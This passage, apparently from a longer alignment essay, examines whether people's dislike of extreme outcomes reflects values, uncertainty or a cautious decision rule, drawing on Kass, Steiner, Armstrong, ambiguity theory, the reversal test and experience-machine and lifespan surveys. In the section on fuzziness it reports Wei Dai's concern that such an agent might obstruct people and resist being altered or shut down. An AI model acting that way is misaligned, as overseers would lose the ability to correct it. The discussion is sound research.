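In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, written after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, Kass (1998) offers a third possibility, that people were right at first and then got used to something bad. Kass complains that IVF and related practices had made the public readier to accept human cloning. Kass grants that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, but adds that the change is not always for the better. In important cases, Kass believes, repugnance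 expresses a wisdom that people cannot fully put into words. For example, few people could adequately justify their horror at incest between consenting adults, but nobody thinks the horror suspect for that reason.

Kass also argues that cloning repels people because they sense a violation of things they rightly hold dear, not because it is strange. This fits poorly with the value reading's penalty on distance from the familiar. Kass treats widespread revulsion as prima facie evidence that something is wrong, which is closer to the epistemic reading. But the evidence concerns a specific violation, and Kass does not expect experience to overturn it.

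The two halves of this position are in some tension. If lasting repugnance at IVF would have confirmed that it was wrong, then by Bayes' rule the fading of that repugnance must count at least slightly in favour of IVF. Kass could answer that people get used to everything, so the repugnance was bound to fade whether or not it was justified. This is consistent, but it means that only the first reaction counts as evidence, and how much to trust that reaction depends on how often first reactions have been right.

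IVF alone is not enough to establish that record. People retell its history because the fears now look exaggerated, and an agent that learned mainly from such stories would conclude that repugnance is usually a mistake. Approval has sometimes been a mistake too. Many doctors welcomed lobotomy, and its inventor shared a Nobel Prize in 1949, but the profession later largely abandoned the operation.

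### Approval from people the change has altered

Sometimes people can approve of a change only after it has made them who they are. Kass doubts that a cloned child could properly consent even retroactively, because the child's makers would have shaped the independence of mind that consent requires. The philosopher L. A. Paul examines a more general form of this problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). In Paul's best-known example, someone has a single chance to become a vampire. All their friends who have done it say they love it and would never go back, but they may love it only because they are now vampires.

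Paul identifies two difficulties in such a choice. People cannot know what being a vampire is like before becoming one, so they cannot judge in advance how much they would value it. The experience may also change what they value, so even a complete description would not settle whether to choose by their present or future preferences. A better estimate would solve only the first difficulty. Paul suggests that people facing these choices can ask instead whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. That question may suit a person deciding about their own life, but it is much less suitable for an agent deciding on behalf of everyone, because many people would not want to find out.

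In the approval calculation, the vampires' enthusiasm is weak evidence that the change is good if the change would make them enthusiastic either way. Suppose living without sleep makes 95% of people content with sleeplessness, whether or not it is good for them. Their approval then leaves the plan at −10, as approval produced by a campaign would, even though nobody intended to influence them.

Philosophers and economists use the term adaptive preferences for wants that people have fitted to their circumstances. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen often cites a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, taken the year after a famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but fewer than 3% of the widows did. Sen concluded that the widows had learned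 to expect very little, not that they were healthier.

An agent that accepted every contented report would therefore approve of worlds in which people had merely given up. But if it ignored everyone whose wants a change had altered, it could never count education as a success, because schooling changes what people want and most of those who vouch for it are educated. Elster proposes distinguishing the cases by bringing back the old options, since a preference learned from experience should survive their return, while one that merely fits what is available should tend to reverse. The agent can run this test only if the change is reversible. In the sleep example, it could let people who have lived without sleep return to sleeping for a year and then ask them again. If they still prefer the sleepless life, resignation is a less likely explanation, although a lasting change in their tastes would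 produce the same answer.

Adaptive preferences also cast doubt on the original dislike. Nobody today can live well without sleep, so people who say they would hate to give it up may be disparaging a life without sleep because they cannot have one. If so, their reluctance could disappear without any manipulation once the option became real. An agent that discounts people's later approval because the change altered them should also ask how far present conditions have shaped their disapproval.

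None of these tests can make later approval count as permission. If a surgeon operates on a patient who has refused, and the patient is grateful a year later, the gratitude may show that the operation was a good idea, but the surgeon still acted without consent. The approval calculation has no term for consent. An epistemic agent that expected the change to please people would make it without asking if it thought it would learn nothing from their answer, and a value agent would do so once it expected their dislike to fade quickly enough. It is also unclear whose permission counts. IVF needed the consent of the couples who used it, so the 28% who were opposed could choose not to use it. A vote to abolish sleep would bind the people who voted against it, and they would not have agreed to the change even if they were expected to be glad of it eventually.

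## Caution as a preference about how to decide

On the decision-rule reading, caution about extreme outcomes is a preference about how to choose under uncertainty, not a value that people place on outcomes or a belief about them. People may care how an agent decides about such outcomes, especially where their own values give no clear answer. A patient, for example, can be pleased with the result of an operation and still object to how the surgeon made the decision to operate.

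Two agents can then share every belief and value and still choose differently. In the sleep example, suppose both think the sleepless world is equally likely to be worth 46, 130 or 214, while ordinary life is worth 100. An agent that goes by the average, 130, abolishes sleep, while one that goes by the worst case, 46, does not. To choose between these rules, designers would have to find out how people want an agent to handle doubt. Such a wish is a meta-preference, a preference about one's preferences or about how others should infer and apply them.

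### Doubt that would survive knowing every fact

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, explains the idea by comparing morality with chess. Someone unsure of a chess rule can resolve the doubt by looking it up or asking a friend. Until then, it makes sense to give each possible rule a probability and average over them. Someone unsure whether they care about the suffering of fish can also learn from research on fish, but Steiner thinks some doubt would remain even if they knew every relevant fact, and that averaging is the wrong way to handle that remaining doubt. One reason is a meta-preference Steiner calls conservatism, which means trusting a model of one's values only within the range where it is valid.

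The remaining doubt comes from having to choose how to describe a person. Suppose someone plans to go to bed early every night and then stays up reading. In one model, they want to sleep but have a weak will, while in another, they want to read and habitually make idle plans. Both models could fit everything the person does. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner argues that even the exact state of someone's brain can leave room for different inferences about what they want, so an agent should learn how people want it to model them instead of searching for their one true set of values. This is circular, because the agent needs some model of people to learn that too, but Steiner considers the circularity acceptable.

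In ordinary life, both models of the late reader lead to much the same recommendations, such as a good lamp and quiet neighbours. The models differ on the sleepless world, which takes away something the person wants under one model and gives them eight more hours a night to read under the other.

Steiner claims that no indescribable paradise lies hidden in the strange worlds where models of people's preferences start to disagree. The notion of human preferences breaks down there, which Steiner regards as bad. If Steiner is right, an agent loses nothing by avoiding such worlds. On the epistemic reading, by contrast, a strange world might be wonderful, but the agent can't tell yet.

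Steiner's claim is plausible if people's values are only what reasonable models attribute to them. Some moral realists would deny this. The philosopher Richard Boyd, for example, treats goodness as a cluster of natural properties that people can investigate much as zoologists investigate tigers. If Boyd is right, doubt about strange worlds is more like doubt about chess, and a hidden paradise is possible. Steiner's claim also gives no reason to avoid a strange world that every reasonable model rates highly.

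A commenter on the post objected that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past and people want AI to invent new technologies. The agent can still favour options on which the models give similar answers. Suppose one invention scores 80 on one model and 90 on another, while a second invention scores 20 and 200. A conservative agent might choose the first, although its average is 85 and the second's is 110. The agent would need to know how much average value people will give up for agreement between the models, and designers have no obvious way to measure that.

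### A default that reflection can override

Armstrong proposes a similar rule in *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* (2019), which is that an agent should automatically penalize situations where the usual associations of a strong preference no longer hold. One example is a race of willing slaves, like the house-elves in the Harry Potter books. People's objection to slavery is closely tied to the fact that slaves don't want to be slaves, so it is unclear what the objection implies for willing ones. Freeing them would thwart their wishes, and forcibly changing their wishes seems objectionable too. Armstrong's advice is to avoid creating such a race and to build robots that aren't conscious.

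The penalty is only a starting point. Armstrong observes that the traditional associations of sexuality no longer hold, and that people who reflect on the result may be fine with it. In such cases, their other preferences and meta-preferences can outweigh the penalty. Armstrong admits that some people may not hold this meta-preference, so an agent that applied it would override those people to some extent.

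A commenter replied that the rule "seems like more of a theorem than an axiom". The reason is essentially the optimizer's curse. An agent may bring about a world it badly overrates, but it only misses an opportunity if it badly underrates one. It should therefore guess low when in doubt, and if it keeps track of a full range of possible estimates, it needs no separate penalty. When the commenter asked again four years later, Armstrong agreed.

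This argument favours the epistemic reading, because it derives the caution from ordinary beliefs about error. But it applies only where an option has a correct value that the agent could overestimate. For example, someone could know everything about a race of willing slaves and still have no settled view on whether it should exist.

### Fuzziness

Armstrong uses a thought experiment to illustrate fuzziness, the doubt that would remain even with full knowledge. It involves someone who has never thought about population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. An AI runs a hundred reasonable simulations of introducing this person to the subject, each presented slightly differently. The person ends up favouring the largest total welfare in 45 runs, the highest average welfare in 15, and a compromise in 40. The AI now knows everything about the person's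 potential opinions, but it still has to decide what to do with them.

The decision can change which world it prefers. Suppose a plan for a much larger but less happy population scores 100 on total welfare, −90 on average welfare and −30 on the compromise, while the present population scores 0 on all of them:

| How the AI settles the ambiguity | Score of the plan |
|---|---|
| Adopt the most frequent view | 100 |
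| Weight the views by 45, 15 and 40 | 19.5 |
| Weight the views equally | −6.7 |
| Use the lowest score | −90 |

Armstrong considers four methods valid: rounding to the most frequent view, both kinds of weighting, and a smoothed version of the lowest score. Weights of 45, 15 and 40 express a choice about how to treat someone whose views are divided, even though they look like probabilities, and no further simulation would show that choice to be correct.

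Wei Dai had earlier objected that an agent with a permanently fuzzy goal would waste resources. In the same exchange with Armstrong, Dai added that people could switch the agent off before it used up too much, but their safety would then depend mostly on the off switch. Dai also thought that such an agent might obstruct people who tried to settle their own values, because once they had done so, their goals would differ from the agent's and they would want to alter it or shut it down.

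Armstrong thinks the waste is worth accepting, but that depends on how likely a sharper goal is to be wrong. Suppose a fuzzy goal is sure to secure 40% of the value people could have, while a sharp goal secures all of it if correct and none if wrong. The sharp goal is better on average only if it has more than a 40% chance of being correct. Armstrong adds that the waste matters less if resources have diminishing returns. If a tenth of the resources provides 90% of the value, an agent could waste the rest and lose only 10% of the value.

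This answers the worry about waste well, but it does not address obstruction. Obstruction matters because Armstrong was also working on ways to construct a better account of human values. If that work succeeded, people would have to replace the fuzzy goal, and the agent might resist.

### Taste and belief in decision theory

Decision theorists have developed precise ways to separate what someone believes from how they like to choose. Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known example in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. A person bets on the colour of the next ball and wins 10 if they are right. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow".

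No single set of probabilities explains both choices. Preferring red to blue suggests that blue has a probability below one third. Preferring "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" suggests that blue is more likely than red, so its probability is above one third. The choices make sense if the person dislikes ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the odds, because the chance of red is known to be one third and that of "blue or yellow" two thirds.

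Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, treat ambiguity as part of a person's beliefs and the attitude to it as part of their tastes. Their rule gives an option f the value

E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])].

Here u is the utility of each result, and π is one candidate for the true odds. The inner average is the option's expected utility if π is right. The function φ transforms that expected utility, and the outer average weights each candidate by μ, the probability that it is right. If φ is a straight line, the person averages the expected utilities, but if φ flattens as it rises, low ones count for more than high ones.

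Suppose someone thinks the urn is equally likely to hold no blue balls or 60, and let φ be the square root. Betting on red is worth 3.33 either way, and its square root is 1.83. Betting on blue is worth 0 or 6.67, so the average of the square roots is only 1.29, and the person bets on red. The average is 2.58 for "blue or yellow" and 2.49 for "red or yellow", so the person picks "blue or yellow", which matches the other choice. Someone with the same beliefs but a straight-line φ would be indifferent both times.

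Choosing by the worst case is the extreme form of this preference, reached as aversion to ambiguity becomes infinite. The standard worst-case model represents a person by a set of possible probabilities. Klibanoff and colleagues point out that if one person's set is wider than another's, that person may know less or may just be more cautious. An AI that plans for the worst of its hypotheses is hard to interpret for the same reason.

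People can also be cautious when they know the odds exactly. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, gives the example of a choice between a stable job with a utility of 4 and a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of yielding 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7, so its expected utility is 4.01. To see where caution could enter, split that total into gains. The worker is certain of at least 1, has an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least another 2, and a 1% chance of 1 more on top:

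1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01.

Buchak allows people to give unlikely gains less weight than their probabilities. If a worker squares each probability, the 80% becomes 64% and the 30% becomes 9%, and the start-up is worth only 3.10. This worker takes the stable job, even though they have the same utilities and probabilities as someone who prefers the start-up.

One could object that the cautious worker must simply dread failure, so the dread is part of the outcome and the caution is a value after all. Buchak argues against redescribing every such choice this way and defends attitude to risk as a separate component of rational choice. Someone who accepts the redescription will see less difference between the decision-rule and value readings.

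Familiarity plays no role in either theory. An agent with either preference would accept a very strange world if it knew exactly how good that world was, and might turn down a familiar gamble.

### Whether to choose by the worst case

If people want an agent to be careful, a simple way to satisfy them is to have it judge every plan by the least favourable value hypothesis. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong argues for building the reason for such caution into the weighted average instead, by comparing what the two rules would do.

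The post sorts the features of a world into groups. Some are valuable, and more of them is better. Others, such as the existence of conscious minds, are necessary, and if any of these is missing, the valuable features no longer count. An agent may know roughly how many features are necessary without knowing which ones.

In a simple example, a world is worth 100 and has 1,000 features that might be necessary for its value, though only one is. (Armstrong's own example has a trillion trillion such features.) A plan would double the world's value but make one of the 1,000 features fail. The plan has a 0.1% chance of destroying everything of value, so its average value is 0.999 × 200 = 199.8, and an averaging agent goes ahead. A worst-case agent refuses because the plan would be worth 0 if the failed feature were the necessary one. If 600 of the features were necessary, the plan's average value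 would be 80 and both agents would refuse. The averaging agent is cautious when it has reason to think that failures are dangerous, whereas the worst-case agent ignores how likely the danger is.

A worst-case agent can also be reckless. Suppose one of the 1,000 features has already failed. On the least favourable hypothesis, the world is worth 0 unless that feature is repaired. The agent would then reduce everything else of value almost to nothing for a one-in-a-million chance of repairing it, because nothing else can raise its worst case.

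Armstrong grants that the general argument is not fully proven, and that a worst-case rule might be safer in practice if people's clever attempts to write down all their preferences backfire. The examples also compare a carefully designed average with a crude minimum. A designer who put as much knowledge about trade-offs into the minimum might end up with a rule very similar to the average.

A commenter raised a harder problem, in which an opponent chooses the unknowns. A driver has to cross ground where an enemy has laid a limited number of landmines, some of them duds, and the driver can't predict where they are. In a simple version, there are two roads and one mine, which has an 80% chance of exploding if driven over. A driver who thinks each road is equally likely to be mined, and who decides by averaging, will take the shorter one. An enemy who expects this will mine that road, and the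 driver will hit an exploding mine 80% of the time. Choosing the road by coin toss lowers the risk to 40%, wherever the mine is. Game theorists find this strategy by asking which placement of the mine would be worst for the driver, much as a worst-case agent would.

Armstrong could reply that an enemy's intentions are the kind of reason a designer can build into the average. But the driver can't assign sensible probabilities to the roads without first working out the worst-case strategy, so the calculation still has to include the worst case.

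An agent's own search can lead it to an outcome with a hidden fault, as it does with marketing worlds, even though no one is deliberately hiding human values from it. A worst-case rule gives some protection, provided that the fault lowers the outcome's value under at least one of the agent's hypotheses.

The weighted average also needs weights. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that evidence is sometimes so poor that any exact probability would be arbitrary, and that people then have alternatives to acting on a best guess. Armstrong expects rough numbers to do little harm compared with leaving a feature out or putting it in the wrong group. That is true in the example with 1,000 features, where the averaging agent makes the same choice for any number of necessary features below 500. But if the agent couldn't tell whether the number was 5 or 900, its choice would depend on a guess.

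### What this reading predicts

The decision-rule reading gives no single answer on whether caution should fade as evidence grows. The table shows what happens if research narrows the possible values of the sleepless world without changing their average. The ambiguity-averse agent uses φ(x) = −e^(−0.02x), converted back to ordinary units of value, and ordinary life is still worth 100:

| Equally likely values | Averaging agent | Ambiguity-averse agent | Worst-case agent |
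|---|---|---|---|
| 46, 130, 214 | 130 | 91 | 46 |
| 90, 130, 170 | 130 | 120 | 90 |
| 110, 130, 150 | 130 | 127 | 110 |

All three agents eventually accept the sleepless world, but they require different amounts of evidence. An observer who saw the worst-case agent change its mind could easily mistake it for one that holds the epistemic reading.

Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, study an ambiguity-averse agent whose information depends on its choices. Such an agent can settle into a habit and never see evidence against it, because it never tries the alternative. An agent that avoided every unfamiliar world would likewise learn little about any of them.

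Theorists also differ on whether ambiguity must disappear with learning. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* reports that earlier models of repeated draws from a single urn imply that it must, but constructs a model in which ambiguity can persist. In an experiment with options on newly listed shares, reported in *The effect of learning on ambiguity attitudes* (2018), people moved towards expected utility as they got more information, but still departed from it substantially when they had the most information.

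If Steiner and Armstrong are right, some disagreement among models of people's values would survive any amount of evidence. Suppose the values 46, 130 and 214 come from three equally good ways of describing what people want. Research on sleep will not narrow that range, so the ambiguity-averse agent will keep refusing, as an agent that holds the value reading might. In the earlier choice between a modest and a radical plan, the ambiguity-averse agent would not switch however many surveys it saw, if they left this kind of disagreement in place.

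A better test for such an agent varies strangeness and disagreement between models separately. If every reasonable model rates a very strange world at 130, the decision-rule agent accepts it, but an agent that penalizes strangeness may not. If the models disagree about something familiar, such as whether to keep a painful promise, the decision-rule agent becomes cautious, but the other agent applies no penalty.

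People who approve of a drastic change afterwards may have had no settled view of it before. They may have formed their view of a sleepless life, for example, by living one, so their approval need not correct an earlier mistake or show that their wants have changed. Whether the agent should then drop its caution depends on how they would want such questions settled. Approval that people reach by reflection can count against Armstrong's default penalty. But someone who accepts reflection as a way to settle their values may still reject years of persuasive films, even if both lead to the same opinion. Steiner counts it as bad behaviour for an AI to resolve conflicts between models of people in a way those people don't like, so approval obtained that way would not remove the agent's reason for caution.

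## What human behaviour can show about the source of the dislike

An agent could observe every choice people make and still not learn from those choices alone why they avoid extreme outcomes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this for a simple model of a person. A reward function R represents what the person wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. A planner p, which contains all of the person's reasoning, including their biases, turns those wants into behaviour π. An observer sees only π and looks for a pair (p, R) that satisfies p(R) = π.

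Any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always produces the observed policy π. Every such pair fits the behaviour perfectly, so the behaviour cannot rule out any reward function.

Suppose someone takes a drug that saves them an hour of sleep a night, but refuses to live in the sleepless world. At least five pairs fit both choices:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
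|---|---|
| More waking time, but not in a strange world | Picks whatever satisfies these wants best |
| As much waking time as possible | Picks well among familiar options, and distrusts estimates about unfamiliar ones |
| As much waking time as possible | Picks well in small matters, and keeps to the present in large ones out of habit |
| Nothing at all | Takes the drug and refuses the sleepless world regardless |
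| Less waking time, and a strange world | Always picks whatever satisfies these wants worst |

The first pair is the value reading and the second is the epistemic reading. In the third, the refusal is a mistake that an agent should disregard. The last two are absurd, but the person's behaviour is no evidence against them.

Scientists choosing among explanations usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any program for a sensible pair can also compute the person's behaviour, and a few more lines turn that behaviour into the pair in the fourth row, so the fourth pair is about as simple as any. The fifth pair is the first with a minus sign in front of both parts, so it is hardly more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a full proof, that the sensible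 pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it operates.

More observation would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Yet people constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions about what someone is likely to want and what counts as a reasonable choice. Nobody can derive these assumptions from behaviour.

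Their example is a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and believe, based on the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Both goals lead her to call, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

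An observer could normally find out by watching Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. This assumes that she wants the same thing in both hands and chooses sensibly when nothing is hidden, which most people would grant. With the same assumptions, a similar test for extreme outcomes is to tell people exactly how good the outcome will be and see how many still refuse it.

### Removing the uncertainty by stipulation

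In the sleep example, the sleepless world scores 90 on the value reading and 42 on the epistemic reading. Both are below the 100 for ordinary life, so people keep ordinary life on either reading. If they were guaranteed that the sleepless world is worth 130 apart from its strangeness, the value reading would still give 90 and predict refusal, but the epistemic reading would give 130 and predict acceptance.

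This works only if people believe the guarantee. Suppose someone without any dislike of strangeness thinks the guarantee is true with probability q, and otherwise falls back on 42. They accept the sleepless world only if

130q + 42(1 − q) > 100,

which requires q to be above about 0.66. Someone who is 60% sure of the guarantee will refuse, just as someone who minds the strangeness would.

The test can also err in the other direction, because a guarantee often makes an outcome better as well as more certain. If the guarantee rules out problems people had expected, V might rise from 130 to 145. The value reading then gives 105, and people accept even though they dislike strangeness as much as before. A researcher could avoid this by keeping the average outcome fixed, for instance by offering one group a sure 130 and another an even chance of 80 or 180.

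A guarantee cannot separate the epistemic reading from the decision-rule reading either, since both predict that caution will disappear along with the doubt. To separate them, a researcher would also have to ask people how good they expect the outcome to be without a guarantee. People who expect it to be better than ordinary life on average, but refuse it until it is guaranteed, are probably following a cautious rule.

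### The reversal test

Another way to probe the dislike is to propose the opposite change. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) introduces this method to detect status quo bias, which it defines as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo.

There is good evidence that people prefer the status quo. In one study, researchers offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who had reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that group, 58.3% kept their service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. In *Revisiting status quo bias*, Xiao, Lam and colleagues repeated four classic scenarios with two samples of just over 300 Americans each, and found strong support for the bias in three of them. All these options were ordinary, so a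 penalty on distance from the familiar range would barely apply to them. Some of people's resistance to extreme outcomes may therefore come from a general preference for the status quo, rather than from a dislike of extremes.

Bostrom and Ord's main example is a safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence. Many people think the results would be bad overall. Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is to ask the same people whether lowering intelligence would be good. If they reject that too, they must think the present level is a local optimum, better than the levels just above and just below it. Few of the many possible levels would be local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one. If the objectors can't explain why it would be, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias.

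Sometimes there is a good reason to dislike a change in either direction. Evolution has probably tuned the ratio of heart size to body size, so raising or lowering it would do harm. Making everyone four inches taller would bring little benefit and would require new clothes, buildings and vehicles. Bostrom and Ord think neither kind of reason applies to intelligence, because modern life makes different demands from life on the savanna and the disruption of adjusting would be temporary.

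They also consider the argument from risk, which is closest to the epistemic reading. They reply that unknown consequences can be better than expected as well as worse. If a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, had debated whether to become as intelligent as modern people, it could not have foreseen literature or music. This reply does not settle whether most large changes make things worse.

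The value reading can also explain why the objectors oppose a change in either direction. If an extra unit of intelligence adds 3 to V and the penalty for strangeness is 5 per unit of change, up or down, a one-unit increase produces a net loss of 2 and a one-unit decrease a net loss of 8. The present level is then a peak wherever it happens to be, so its being a peak is no coincidence. Bostrom and Ord set this explanation aside because they want a sound ethical judgement, which they think is more than a record of what someone likes. They do count people's emotional reactions among the consequences of a change. An agent that is trying to learn what people want can't dismiss this explanation as easily.

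The test is also weaker for extreme outcomes. Suppose people need eight hours of sleep, but it would be best to need six. Someone who thinks it would be worse to need either seven and a half hours or eight and a half is wrong about seven and a half. But they would be right to reject both zero and sixteen. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the test's verdict is less definite when the proposed change is very large.

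Their double reversal test deals with more of the objections. In it, a poison enters the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and it seems clear that people should use it. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than ever before. Should they add more poison to stay as they are?

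Bostrom and Ord think that would be absurd. But people who let the poison disappear end up as intelligent as they would have been if they had used the therapy with no poison in the water. Anyone who accepts this result in the first case needs a reason other than the result itself to reject it in the second.

For an increase in intelligence, the double reversal test counts against both the value reading and the epistemic reading, because the more intelligent society is equally unfamiliar and equally hard to evaluate however people arrive at it. If people oppose the therapy in ordinary times but would let the poison disappear and leave them more intelligent, they seem to object to the intervention rather than its result. This objection is closer to Cohen's complaint about universal mastery than to a penalty on strange outcomes.

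Still, Bostrom and Ord rely on their own judgement here and report no survey. Their example also makes the alternative very unattractive, since most people would refuse to poison a water supply even if they had doubts about what would happen otherwise. The change in the example is small, and it is less obvious that people would let the poison disappear if that would leave them as far above their present selves as modern humans are above *Australopithecus*.

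### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that can give people any experiences they like. While connected, they do not know that the experiences are artificial. Philosophers have mostly used the example to argue that people want contact with reality as well as pleasure. It can also test whether people dislike an extreme outcome even when the estimate of its value is assumed to be reliable, because the example stipulates that the machine works perfectly and that life inside it is more enjoyable than life outside.

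Most people say they would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports a 2012 survey that gave one of seven versions of the question to each student in four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Of the 79 who answered Nozick's version, 66 (84%) preferred reality.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34% of Weijers's students who chose reality gave reasons that contradicted the scenario, such as a fear that the machine would break down. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 39% of laypeople who chose reality and 46% of philosophers imagined the scenario incorrectly in some way. If all of Weijers's doubters are left out, about 44 students still prefer reality and 13 prefer the machine, a 77% majority for reality. Stated doubts therefore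 explain only a little of the result, though some students may have had doubts they did not write down.

When students called the machine scary or unnatural, Weijers also counted that as a failure of imagination. The encyclopedia article objects that artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. If the dislike reflects a value, someone who says "it's unnatural" may be sincerely reporting what they mind.

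The refusals do not show whether people dislike the machine because it is strange or because it is unreal. A wish for contact with reality belongs in V, alongside health and friendship. To separate these two explanations, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story in 2010. Students imagined learning that they had spent their whole life so far inside a machine, and chose whether to leave. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) lists three versions, with 24 students in each. In one, students were told that in real life they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail. In another, they were told that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. In the third, they were told nothing about their real life.

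Only 3 of the 24 students chose reality when it meant prison. The encyclopedia article cites this 13% as evidence of status quo bias without mentioning the prison, although avoiding prison is reason enough to stay in the machine. The other versions are more informative. About as many students chose reality when it meant an artist's life as when they knew nothing about the life outside. When De Brigard added that life outside was not at all like the life they had experienced, 59% stayed in the machine. Basil Smith later ran a similar version with a more varied sample from two countries, and 71% stayed.

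People who cared only about reality would have left the machine. The results fit the value reading if the familiar range depends on the life someone has actually led, because in the scenario these students had been living in the machine. The results also fit the epistemic reading, because the students knew their machine lives in detail and knew almost nothing about the alternative beyond a single phrase about Monaco. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) names risk aversion as another possible influence, which would support the decision-rule reading. With 24 students in a group, a result near 50% could be off by about 20 points in either direction.

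Weijers tried to remove the pull of the status quo step by step:

| Change to the question | Fall in the share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Remove distracting features of Nozick's story | 16 points |
| Choose for a stranger instead of oneself | 12 points |
| Say that the stranger has already spent half their time in the machine | 12 points |

After all three changes, 55% thought the stranger should choose the machine. Only the last change directly removes the status quo, and it accounts for 12 of the 40 points. Two earlier surveys, from 2011, found a similar gap, with 60% choosing the machine when there was no clear status quo and 48% when there was. So people seem to have a real but modest preference for the status quo in these cases. About 45% of the students chose reality even for a stranger who was equally used to both lives. Unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for their choice, and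 a better one is that they value reality itself.

People may also fear losing something more specific than familiarity, such as their relationships. Smith objected that De Brigard's students would have had to leave behind everyone they knew. Weijers tested whether relationships mattered to American online workers. When only the respondent could enter the machine, 42% of 140 people said they should accept a place in it, compared with 68% of 101 people when all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own. In both cases, respondents knew they would meet only simulated people inside.

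This 26-point difference suggests that much of the resistance came from attachment to particular people, as Cohen's and Nebel's arguments about existing valuable things would predict. A penalty on strangeness could also explain the difference, because a reality without one's family is itself strange and would therefore be less attractive. So could the epistemic reading, because the machine is probably safe if everyone a person trusts has chosen it. In a later talk, *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) asks whether wanting to keep one's relationships is a bias at all. Weijers leaves that question open but concludes that people matter more to most of us than places do.

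People resist an offer less when it is less disruptive. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared the machine with a pill that gives pleasant experiences, and found that 29% accepted the machine while 53% accepted the pill. A pill is more familiar, so either reading could explain the difference. But the pill also lets people go on living in the real world, so strangeness isn't the only difference between the two offers.

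### Long lives in guaranteed health

Lifespan is easier to study because a survey can vary how extreme the outcome is. When nobody promises good health, most people want a fairly ordinary lifespan. *To Live or Die* describes a survey of 715 students in Austria, Norway, Poland and Russia, in which 25.8% wanted to reach 100.

These people may be picturing decades of frailty. In *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016) asked 1,000 people online whether they wanted to live to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely. Each person answered for three cases, in which only their mind, only their body, or both would stay young. In the first two cases, 65.3% chose 85. When both would stay young, only about 20% chose 85, and 42% wanted to live indefinitely. Donner and colleagues conclude that people reject longer lives because they wrongly assume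 those lives would mean longer frailty.

That conclusion favours the epistemic reading, since the reluctance would come from a poor forecast. But the comparison exaggerates the effect. In two of the three questions, respondents were told that either their mind or their body would decline, and anyone who values health has a reason to avoid a long life on those terms. This is the problem of a guarantee that changes V as well as the uncertainty. A second survey of 1,500 people made a better comparison. A majority (57.4%) wanted to live to 120 or longer even without guaranteed health, and with the guarantee the share was 74.4%, 17 percentage points higher.

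A new survey makes the evidence less clear. *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications* (Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on home interviews with 2,003 adults in Singapore in the summer of 2024. The interviewers asked how long people would want to live if they could keep optimal physical and mental health forever. Roughly 65% chose a lifespan between 60 and 90 years, and only about 8% wanted to live past 120.

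Given nearly the same promise, most Americans chose very long lives and most Singaporeans chose normal ones. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on culture as well as on how the question describes health, and they cite an earlier comparison in which Americans and Germans wanted longer lives than people in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The surveys also recruited people differently and offered different lists of ages, which may explain some of the gap. If the gap is mostly cultural, an agent that estimated people's dislike of long lives from Americans would badly misjudge Singaporeans.

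The Singapore result is some of the better evidence for the value reading, because the question removed the usual worry by specifying good health, and most people still preferred a familiar lifespan. It is not decisive, because the question did not specify that respondents' spouses and friends would live as long, or that respondents would have enough money. People may have had those losses in mind, and they belong in V.

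The answers may also be less firm than they look. People in Singapore who wanted longer lives were no more willing than others to take medicines that might improve their health as they aged. Their willingness depended on how effective and risky they thought the medicines were, and on how much they worried about disease. But the interviewers presented the medicines as a way to optimize health and did not mention longer life, so respondents had little reason to connect the medicines with living longer.

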